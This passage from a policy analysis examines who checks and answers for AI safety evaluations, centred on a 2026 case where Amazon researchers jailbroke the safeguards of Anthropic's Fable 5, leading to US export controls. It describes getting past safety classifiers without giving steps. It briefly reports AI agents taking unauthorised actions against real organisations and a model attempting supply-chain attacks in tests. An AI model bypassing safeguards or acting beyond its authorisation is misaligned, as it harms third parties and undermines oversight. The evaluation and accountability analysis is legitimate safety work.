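A government should not be very reassured by the lack of proven bias, but it should not treat an evaluator's tie to a developer as proof of bias either. Scale, for example, may have judged Meta fairly. A government can reasonably ask more of an evaluator with a close tie, such as fuller disclosure or a second team's opinion, without accusing it of anything.

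### Would anyone be left?

Evaluators can fairly reply that a field with no ties would lack expertise. Only developers have unreleased frontier models, so anyone who has tested one has dealt with a developer, either directly or through a government. Few people understand both virology and language models, and those who do tend to know one another and write papers together. Even the Frontier Model Forum lists extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment. An agency that refused to hire anyone who had worked with a developer might end up with testers who didn't know how to prompt a model properly and so missed a real danger.

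The need for expertise is a good defence of past work and shared research, and perhaps of some fees from developers. It is a much weaker defence of shareholdings, board seats and undisclosed clients, because none of these makes anyone better at testing a model. NIST chose Scale as a partner four months before Meta bought 49% of it, so Scale's skill at building tests did not depend on Meta's stake.

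## What happens when a private assessment moves a government to act?

Scale tests AI models while a developer, Meta, owns nearly half of it. In a June 2026 case, the assessor instead owned part of the developer. Amazon, one of the largest investors in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5. About a day later, the Commerce Department restricted that model and a sister model, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. Amazon was not under contract to the government for this work. The case shows what can happen when officials rely on a private finding without the protections a contract could include.

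### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, both versions of the same underlying system, on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards.

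Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

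That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon and makes the company's part sound almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name them, so the public can't tell whether any of them competes with Anthropic.

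Accounts of Friday differ too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. An export-control expert told Reuters that Lutnick had relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that the Commerce Department had never used before (*US saw risk of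 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters story in Dawn, 2026).

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also argued that because Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, it could hardly call a gap in the barrier around Mythos trivial.

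Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Its longer account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left that out, although it was probably the detail most likely to worry an official. Anthropic then had other models try the same thing, and at least eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

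The two sides used different baselines. Anthropic compared Fable's answers with what people could already get from other models. Officials were more concerned with the capabilities behind the safeguards, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both sides could be right, because the jailbreak may have given a hacker nothing new and still have shown that the safeguards between the public and a far more capable system could be bypassed.

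The danger then depended on which blocked requests the jailbreak let through. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the jailbreak let through only requests in that margin. Amazon's tests could not settle this. The researchers used software with known flaws and software in which they had planted flaws. If much weaker models could find the same flaws, the test was too easy to show the most a jailbroken Fable could do.

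Katie Moussouris was the only outsider known to have read Amazon's report. She runs the security company Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and spent years helping to renegotiate international export rules so that they did not hamper defensive security work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work, and that preventing this would make the model worse for defenders. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software and that officials had misread it (Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

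Moussouris was well qualified to judge the report, but Anthropic chose her and showed it to her privately. The company might not have shown it to an expert it expected to be alarmed. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it strongly suggests that security teams valued these models.

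### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reported that an April filing valued Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion on paper. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing. These ties gave Amazon strong reasons to keep quiet, which makes its warning more believable. Fortune (2026) offers the charitable explanation that the findings unnerved Amazon and it wanted to keep the government informed, but reports that some analysts were more cynical.

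Amazon also had interests on the other side. It develops its own AI models, so it gains if a competitor's best product disappears. It also sells cloud services to public bodies and benefits if officials see it as a responsible partner. Outsiders can't tell which of these interests mattered most, if any did. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model.

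Officials could have got round these mixed motives by repeating the work, since a jailbreak either succeeds or fails, whoever found it.

### Who checked?

The government had already looked at Fable's safeguards before the release. Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Axios' source said only that it had not objected. If officials approved Fable, they reversed their own judgement within days because of new evidence, but if they only raised no objection, they may not have made a judgement at all.

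It is much less clear who checked Amazon's finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said no other department had reviewed the order, because the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026).

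Kessler's answer leaves open whether CAISI examined Amazon's report before Lutnick sent the letter. Security researchers did test the findings before officials decided to act, according to iClarified's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal story. They would have had about a day, which is long enough to confirm that a jailbreak works, and probably to try the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic says it had done by Friday evening, but hardly long enough to find out what else the jailbreak could unlock.

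Amazon's report may also have mattered less than the timing suggests. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

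Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision. But an administration that already distrusted a company might have accepted bad news about it too readily.

If officials had secret evidence about China, the order may have been better justified than the public argument over the jailbreak suggests. Just Security pointed out at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Nobody outside the government could tell whether Amazon's researchers had changed officials' minds or given them an opportunity to do what some already wanted.

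### The fix, and the government's verdict on it

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the first few days of talks produced no deal. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He left the restrictions on Fable in place and kept the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable worldwide.

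In the meantime Anthropic had taken less than three weeks to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That speed lends some support to the administration's complaint that Anthropic could have acted instead of arguing. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, much as Moussouris had warned.

CAISI tested the safeguards, and Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tried both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Two months later a law firm's summary, Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), described the new classifier as "independently validated". That is a generous reading of one sentence Anthropic wrote about its own product. The sentence gives no method, scores or reservations, all of which a reader would need to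 judge how strong the validation was.

The sentence is also awkward for the Commerce Department. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see how its assessment supported the order, as Kessler implied, unless it also thought they were too weak for a model like Mythos. CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls and was now negotiating their removal, so it could not easily have contradicted either decision in public.

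As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on procedures for future models, according to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw (The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, help from its technical staff, and a significant amount of computing power. This will help CAISI, which has a small budget, but it will also make CAISI more dependent on a company whose models it has to judge.

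Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer. According to Bove (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A developer hoping to avoid the same treatment would learn little from that about what to fix.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

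- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A scale like this would have given the two sides something definite to argue about in June. But companies that make or sell these models have an interest in a scale that counts few jailbreaks as severe. In procurement terms, this is a biased ground rules problem, and a government that adopted the scale unchanged would let the industry decide when officials should worry.

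### Who could contest the decision?

Anthropic could argue with officials, but at first it had little specific information to respond to. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic had to work from a report it believed was the basis for the order, though it did not know for certain. Lawyers doubted that export law covers a model that people use over the internet, but the company complied and negotiated.

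Anthropic also had advantages that most companies lack. Amodei could phone senior officials, the company could fly engineers to Washington over a weekend, and dozens of well-known security experts took its side. A start-up with one product, given the same 90 minutes, might have failed before it was proved right. Anthropic's customers had even less say. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the government did not warn or consult customers when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

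On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order, identify any contractors or outside evaluators who had helped prepare them, and say whether the department had tested other models by the same standard. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler at the hearing about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny it. In August five senators were still asking what process a company could use to challenge a restriction.

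Kessler had to appear before Congress and answer questions, though the answers were unhelpful. Amazon supplied what may have been the decisive evidence but had no comparable duty, and no agreement required it to explain its methods to officials, Anthropic or anyone else.

### What a contract could have added

Officials were right to listen to Amazon. The people who know a product best usually have a stake in it, so a government that ignored warnings from interested parties would miss many real dangers. Blake Percival, for example, had a financial stake in his lawsuit against USIS. But the Justice Department took about two years to join that suit, and officials could not wait that long to decide whether a model was helping hackers.

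A contract could have made a fast decision safer by requiring Amazon to declare its shareholding and competing products, hand over its full results, and answer questions from the people checking them. Under the EU's rules, Amazon would have struggled to qualify as an independent expert.

Contracts don't always include such terms, as UK AISI's agreement with Faculty shows. Officials who pay for a report can also still act on it too quickly or keep their reasons secret. Amazon's shareholding was already public knowledge, so officials would have learned nothing new from a declaration. The duty to hand over results and answer questions would have been more useful, because the main uncertainty was what the jailbreak could do.

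The government can still act on a private finding in the same way. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change", but didn't define what change would be enough. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, and the companies' competitors and investors know this too.

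## Who answers when a contracted assessment is wrong?

Amazon had no duty to explain its finding about Fable 5, but a contractor must at least answer to the agency that hired it. The kind of mistake partly determines whether anyone else can get answers. A contractor can pass a dangerous model, or it can raise a false alarm that leads officials to restrict a safe one.

A contractor that wants to avoid trouble has some reason to err towards passing models, because that kind of mistake is less likely to be noticed or challenged. Suppose a firm tells CAISSI that a model gives novices no real help with chemistry, and a year later someone uses the model to make a poison. The victims may never learn that the model was tested, and if nobody misuses it, the mistake may never come to light. Now suppose the firm reports that the model helps a great deal, and officials get the release delayed, though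 a textbook would have helped just as much. The developer notices at once, knows the model better than anyone and can afford lawyers.

| Mistake | Who | Who can demand an explanation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model passed | Contractor | The agency, public auditors, a court if victims sue | Lost contracts, damages |
| Dangerous model passed | Agency | Legislators, public auditors | Criticism, budget cuts, new managers; rarely a court order |
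| Dangerous model passed | Developer | Victims in court; in the EU, the AI Office | Damages, EU fines |
| Safe model restricted | Contractor | The agency, public auditors | Lost contracts; the developer can seldom sue |
| Safe model restricted | Agency | Legislators, public auditors, sometimes a court | A court may cancel the decision |
| Safe model restricted | Developer | The agency | Lost sales until officials change their minds |

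Passing a government test would not protect a developer much. The American tests are voluntary and certify nothing, so victims could still sue the developer for negligence. A developer that deliberately misled the testers would face more serious consequences. Knowingly making a false statement to US federal officials about something important is a crime. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that supplies misleading information up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

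### What Faculty's contract provides

The UK AI Safety Institute hired Faculty in 2024, through a government list of approved AI suppliers, to study ways around models' safeguards. Its order form is short and leaves most legal questions to version 1.0.2 of the government's Core Terms for such lists. Other versions of those terms are very similar to one another, so they are a fair guide to what Faculty agreed to, though not proof of it.

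The form bases Faculty's liability on clause 11.2 of the Core Terms and on yearly charges of £298,630. The *DPS Appointment Form* (2022) from Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing body, sets the conditions for joining the supplier list and replaces "£5 million or 150%" in that clause with "£1 million or 100%". The most Faculty could owe the institute for a year's mistakes was probably £1 million if that change carries over to individual orders, and £5 million if it does not. The next version of the terms, Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2021), sets the limit at 125% of yearly charges, or about £373,000 for a contract of this size.

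A liability cap weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a firm saves £100,000 by testing for two weeks less than it should. If it can lose at most £1 million, the saving is worth the risk unless the chance of having to pay exceeds 10%. If it had to cover the full cost of a £20 million attack on a hospital network, any chance above 0.5% would deter it. But few small specialists could insure against losses of that size, so without a cap the institute might have had no bidders. The 2021 terms have no cap for fraud or for deaths and injuries caused by negligence.

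Under the same terms, a supplier must work with "reasonable skill and care" and follow good industry practice. These duties are harder to enforce for AI testing than for an established trade such as plumbing, because good practice is less settled. Even the American guidance on uplift studies is still a draft. A firm that missed an attack could often argue that its competitors would have missed it too.

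Ownership of Faculty's results is less clear. Under the 2021 terms, the buyer owns any new intellectual property and the supplier can use it only for the contract. But the list that UK AISI used has "bespoke" intellectual-property terms for AI, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A firm that owned its findings could publish them or sell them to the developers whose safeguards it had studied.

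The standard wording on publicity favours the government. Crown Commercial Service's *RM3764.3 DPS core terms v2.1* (2020), written for a different list, bars a supplier from publicising any part of a contract without written consent. Both these terms and the 2021 ones let the government end a contract at once if the supplier embarrasses it or reduces public trust in it. A firm bound by such a clause would take a risk by telling a journalist that officials had misread its report. The 2020 terms also stop outsiders from enforcing the contract, so a developer could not sue under it if the firm did less testing than the government had paid for.

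Buyers on the AI list can add optional schedules on security, background checks and secret matters. The institute added none of them to Faculty's order, although the task was to map the "attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of closed AI systems (BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*), and a leaked map of ways around AI safeguards could do a lot of harm. A health ministry order from the same year, for software that reads chest X-rays, did include the security schedule (Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024)). The ministry may have included it to protect patients' data, and Faculty's order does refer to the government's general security policy.

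### Can the public get the evidence?

Anyone can request an American agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold classified information, internal advice, and confidential commercial information it received from a company. The Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company no longer has to show that disclosure would seriously damage its competitive position. Information now qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. This standard would probably cover most test results on unreleased models.

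The public may be unable to obtain records that stay with a contractor. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes drugs. The government had used the study's findings and had a right to the data, but had never taken copies. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were therefore not agency records. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), an appeals court ruled the opposite way on data held by a contractor, because the agency had tightly controlled the work. A 2007 amendment covers records that a contractor stores for an agency as a records manager, which is not what an AI evaluator does.

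If a firm gives CAISSI a ten-page report and keeps the transcripts of its tests, a requester might get a redacted copy of the report and never see the transcripts. Another expert would need those transcripts to tell whether the testers had prompted the model badly.

British law is broader on this point. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf, which could include test records that Faculty kept for the institute, but not Faculty's own business files. Before withholding information to protect commercial interests or national security, officials must weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt without this weighing. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

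The 2020 contract terms give a supplier 48 hours to tell the government about a request. Officials may consult the supplier, but their decision about what to release "does not need to be reasonable". *List of changes for version 1.3 of the Mid-Tier Contract* describes newer wording that is more polite and also leaves the decision to the buyer. These clauses stop a contractor from vetoing disclosure of an embarrassing report, but officials must still comply with the Act.

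In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right to documents that the Commission has written or received and still holds. This right would cover a report from FAR.AI's group to the AI Office, but probably not working notes that the group kept. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester can ask it to reconsider and then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

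### What auditors and legislators can see

Public auditors can usually get more information than the public can. The Department of Health and Social Care's order defines an audit to include collecting information for Parliament and letting the National Audit Office examine whether a department has spent its money well. Faculty's order incorporates the same schedule of definitions. The 2021 terms require suppliers to keep their records for seven years and let auditors into their premises. The 2020 terms also allow officials to disclose confidential information when Parliament asks for it.

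The GAO and the European Court of Auditors do similar work in the United States and the EU. All three audit bodies are good at finding missing invoices and badly supervised contracts, as the GAO showed with the intelligence agencies. To find out whether a firm had overlooked a dangerous ability in a model, they would have to hire specialists, probably from the small group that does the contracted work.

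Legislators can question officials in public, but they need to know what to ask. Members of the House asked the Commerce Department to name any contractors behind the Fable order, which shows they did not know whether there were any. A committee with access to secrets could learn more, though it could not explain its conclusions to voters.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Some of the secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, and some keeps details of successful attacks from future attackers. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an article on procurement and the June executive order, Tillipman (2026) expects developers to game a public test set for frontier models almost immediately. Developers might also refuse to share unreleased models with a government that could not keep their secrets.

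Tillipman objects to hiding the standard as well as the questions. Outsiders will see neither the classified benchmark for "covered" models nor its threshold. The "covered" label is only a warning about risk, but Tillipman expects agencies to start favouring developers that take part in the review, because few agencies can test a frontier model themselves. A developer could then lose government business because of a test score without learning what score it needed.

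This distinction between questions and standards seems right. An attacker learns little from knowing who tested a model, who paid them, how long they had, or what baseline they used, and those facts would help an outside expert spot a weak assessment. Thresholds are harder, because a developer that knew the exact score could train its model to fall just below it, much as the readings in Gujarat clustered just inside the legal limit. But if the threshold is kept entirely secret, the developer can't tell whether officials applied it fairly.

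The need for secrecy also changes with time. Faculty's findings would have been most dangerous while the weaknesses it found were still open. Publication is less risky once developers have fixed those weaknesses or withdrawn the models, although some methods may still work on newer systems. CAISSI's halt to publication applies to old and new results alike.

### Penalties for the contractor

The easiest penalty is to stop hiring the firm. Under the 2021 British terms, a buyer can end a contract without giving a reason on 90 days' notice, though 90 days is most of a five-month contract like Faculty's. An agency can end a contract early or refuse to renew it without going to court, but it has to notice the mistake and be willing to admit that it relied on bad work. The US personnel agency defended most of USIS's files even after the firm was accused of fraud.

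Debarment is more severe because it stops a firm from winning contracts across the government. American officials can normally debar a firm for up to three years, for reasons that include fraud and serious failures to perform. The purpose is to protect the government rather than to punish the firm. In Britain, a law in force since February 2025 lets ministers put suppliers on a national debarment list. Debarment is a strong threat to a firm that depends on public contracts, but an agency with only two suppliers of biological tests may hesitate to debar one because it would then depend on the other.

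The False Claims Act applies only to contractors that knew a claim for payment was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or were reckless about whether it was true. A firm that billed for 100 hours of red-teaming and did 20 has probably made a false claim, but a team that worked hard and prompted a model badly has not. The government may also struggle to prove its losses, as it did in the SAIC case. Tillipman points out that a lead contractor can face such a suit if failures among its AI suppliers make its own certifications false, so it has a reason to check their work.

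People harmed by a careless assessment could try suing the contractor for negligence. British courts have faced similar questions about ships and aircraft. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a private non-profit inspection society had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the society owed no duty of care to the cargo's owners, partly because it worked for the general safety of shipping. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

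By analogy, someone poisoned with the help of a model that an assessor wrongly passed would have a better claim than a company that lost only money. Either would still have to prove that a competent test would have found the danger, that officials would have acted on it, and that the attacker could not simply have used another model. A developer that lost sales because of a false alarm would probably fail before the court considered what caused the loss, because British and American courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss against a careless firm that had no contract with the claimant and had not taken responsibility for the claimant's interests.

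### When the government gave the instructions

American contractors have an extra defence if they did what the government told them to do. It dates from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a firm that had damaged private land while doing authorised work on the Missouri River escaped liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court extended similar protection to makers of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government about any dangers known to the maker but not to the government.

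Two rulings in 2026 limited these defences. One, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), arose from a 2016 bombing at an American base in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured while confronting him, sued Fluor for negligence. Army investigators had found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise Nayeb as its contract required. But the majority opinion acknowledges that the military had approved Nayeb for the job, knowing that he had once been involved with the Taliban.

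The justices ruled 6–3 that the suit could go ahead. *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed the very conduct the claimant complains about, and Fluor had allegedly disobeyed its instructions. The three dissenters objected that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army, so a court would have to judge military decisions and might have to examine sensitive documents. They also worried that the risk of lawsuits would make contractors harder to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026).

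The other ruling concerned GEO Group, a company that immigration detainees had sued over its labour policies. The trial court had rejected GEO's defence because the immigration agency had not explicitly required those policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. The Supreme Court unanimously decided that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses this argument before trial therefore cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026)). A large company can afford a trial, but the cost could ruin a small non-profit evaluator even if it eventually won.

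None of these cases involved AI, but their reasoning applies fairly well to it. If CAISSI ordered a test with 500 questions and two attempts at each, a firm that did exactly that would have a good defence, even if a longer test would have found a danger. It would lose that defence if it skipped half the questions. If the contract asked only for "high quality" research and left the method to the firm, the firm would struggle to argue that the government had directed its choices. If courts applied the third condition in *Boyle* to services, a firm that knew 500 questions were too few would also have to tell the agency to keep its defence.

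These rules can leave victims with nobody in government to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over its employees' negligence, but it excludes policy choices that the law leaves to officials, and it does not cover contractors. If CAISSI chose a weak test for policy reasons and a firm carried it out faithfully, both might escape liability. Victims could then sue only the developer and the attacker. Congress could expand or limit liability, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has already shielded contractors from lawsuits over atomic weapons tests.

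### Challenging the decision in court

A developer that thinks officials restricted its model because of a bad study can sometimes ask a court to cancel the decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision rationally, rather than redoing the science themselves. An agency may rely on someone else's study, but it can't ignore obvious faults in it. In *Ergon-West Virginia v. EPA* (2018), an appeals court cancelled the EPA's refusal to exempt a small refinery from fuel rules. The EPA had relied on a score from the Department of Energy without dealing with errors in the scoring that the refinery had pointed out.

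To challenge a contracted assessment in court, the developer would have to see enough of the contractor's study to find its errors, and it would need a final decision with legal consequences. A critical test report probably doesn't count, and neither does a delay that the developer accepted. Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, describes this as licensing in all but name. Because OpenAI had agreed to the delay, it had no order to challenge.

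Anthropic did have an order, but the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, which is much harder than showing that officials misread a report. The June executive order on AI testing gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any restriction on a model, whatever power the government uses. Tillipman expects a company that loses a federal contract to be able to challenge the published terms, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them.

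Someone who thinks the government wrongly passed a dangerous model has even less chance in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and CAISI has no power to restrict a model. UK AISI only gives advice, so a British court would have little to review until a minister acted on it. The court would then ask whether the minister's decision was rational and whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to find out the facts.

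Developers have the most recourse in the EU, where the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European court rejected a drug company's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which ministers had imposed although a scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court ruled that public authorities, not their experts, must decide how much risk society should accept, but that authorities that reject expert advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. If the AI Office has too few biologists to write such reasons, it may end up following a contractor's advice that it doubts.

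## Which arrangements would make the assessments more trustworthy?

Courts rarely correct a bad assessment in time to matter, so a government has more to gain from organising the work well beforehand. It could test models with its own staff, use research centres that work mainly for the state, let an intermediary assign the assessors, or keep hiring contractors on stricter terms. These options differ in who selects and pays the assessor, who checks the work and who publishes the results. They need time and skilled people, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

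### Testing by government staff

The government pays CAISI's employees, so a developer can't reward a lenient report with another contract. The centre's difficulties in 2026 came from politics and a budget of only $10 million. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

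The centre also began saying much less in public. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November, former officials were saying that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. An official who hears a finding informally can ask for softer wording without leaving a record, and if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no final version to question.

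Supporters of the change may be right that it could raise the centre's standing, since politicians can easily ignore an obscure office, even an independent one. A bigger budget would also help CAISSI check its contractors' work, but it would not protect a finding the White House disliked.

In July, however, UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out jointly with the American centre. They found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The White House had little reason to suppress that result, so its publication is weak evidence of what would happen to an unwelcome one. It does suggest that a foreign partner can be a useful second way to get results published.

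UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, and it publishes far more. In 2026 it released evaluations of named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It also disclosed its own failure in a routine hacking test, during which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations.

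An institute that mainly wanted to please developers or protect its own reputation would probably have withheld some of this. But UK AISI investigated its own incident, and outsiders see only what it chooses to release. Brundage and colleagues say it shares a relatively large but still limited amount.

UK AISI has little more formal independence from politicians than CAISSI does. It sits inside a ministry, and a minister set its current remit by letter, so another letter could change it. Its publications show that civil servants can release findings that embarrass companies, but we can't tell from them what would happen if ministers badly wanted to hide a finding.

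Making assessors public employees leaves political pressure in place and removes only part of the commercial pressure. Both institutes still need developers to give them unreleased models. UK AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By August OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The request may have been sincere, and the centre needs the money, but an agency that relies on a developer's lobbying risks losing that support if it criticises the developer.

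Agencies under political control can still publish their results. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where government staff crash cars into walls and publish the data. Those staff also work for the executive branch, but car buyers are used to seeing the results and would notice if publication stopped. CAISI had no comparable routine, which probably made its reports easier to halt.

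### Research centres that work for the state

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) can be free of developers' money without being a government office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu, proposes that these centres run the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu worries that no outsider is responsible for catching mistakes, because the NSA both helps write the benchmarks and decides which models meet them.

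Under Liu's plan, the agencies would still write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would order a test from a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which would run it on secure computers and keep the full logs. The centre would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would then decide. Liu suggests four FFRDCs that already do AI and cybersecurity work: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one centre each run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and Carnegie Mellon University.

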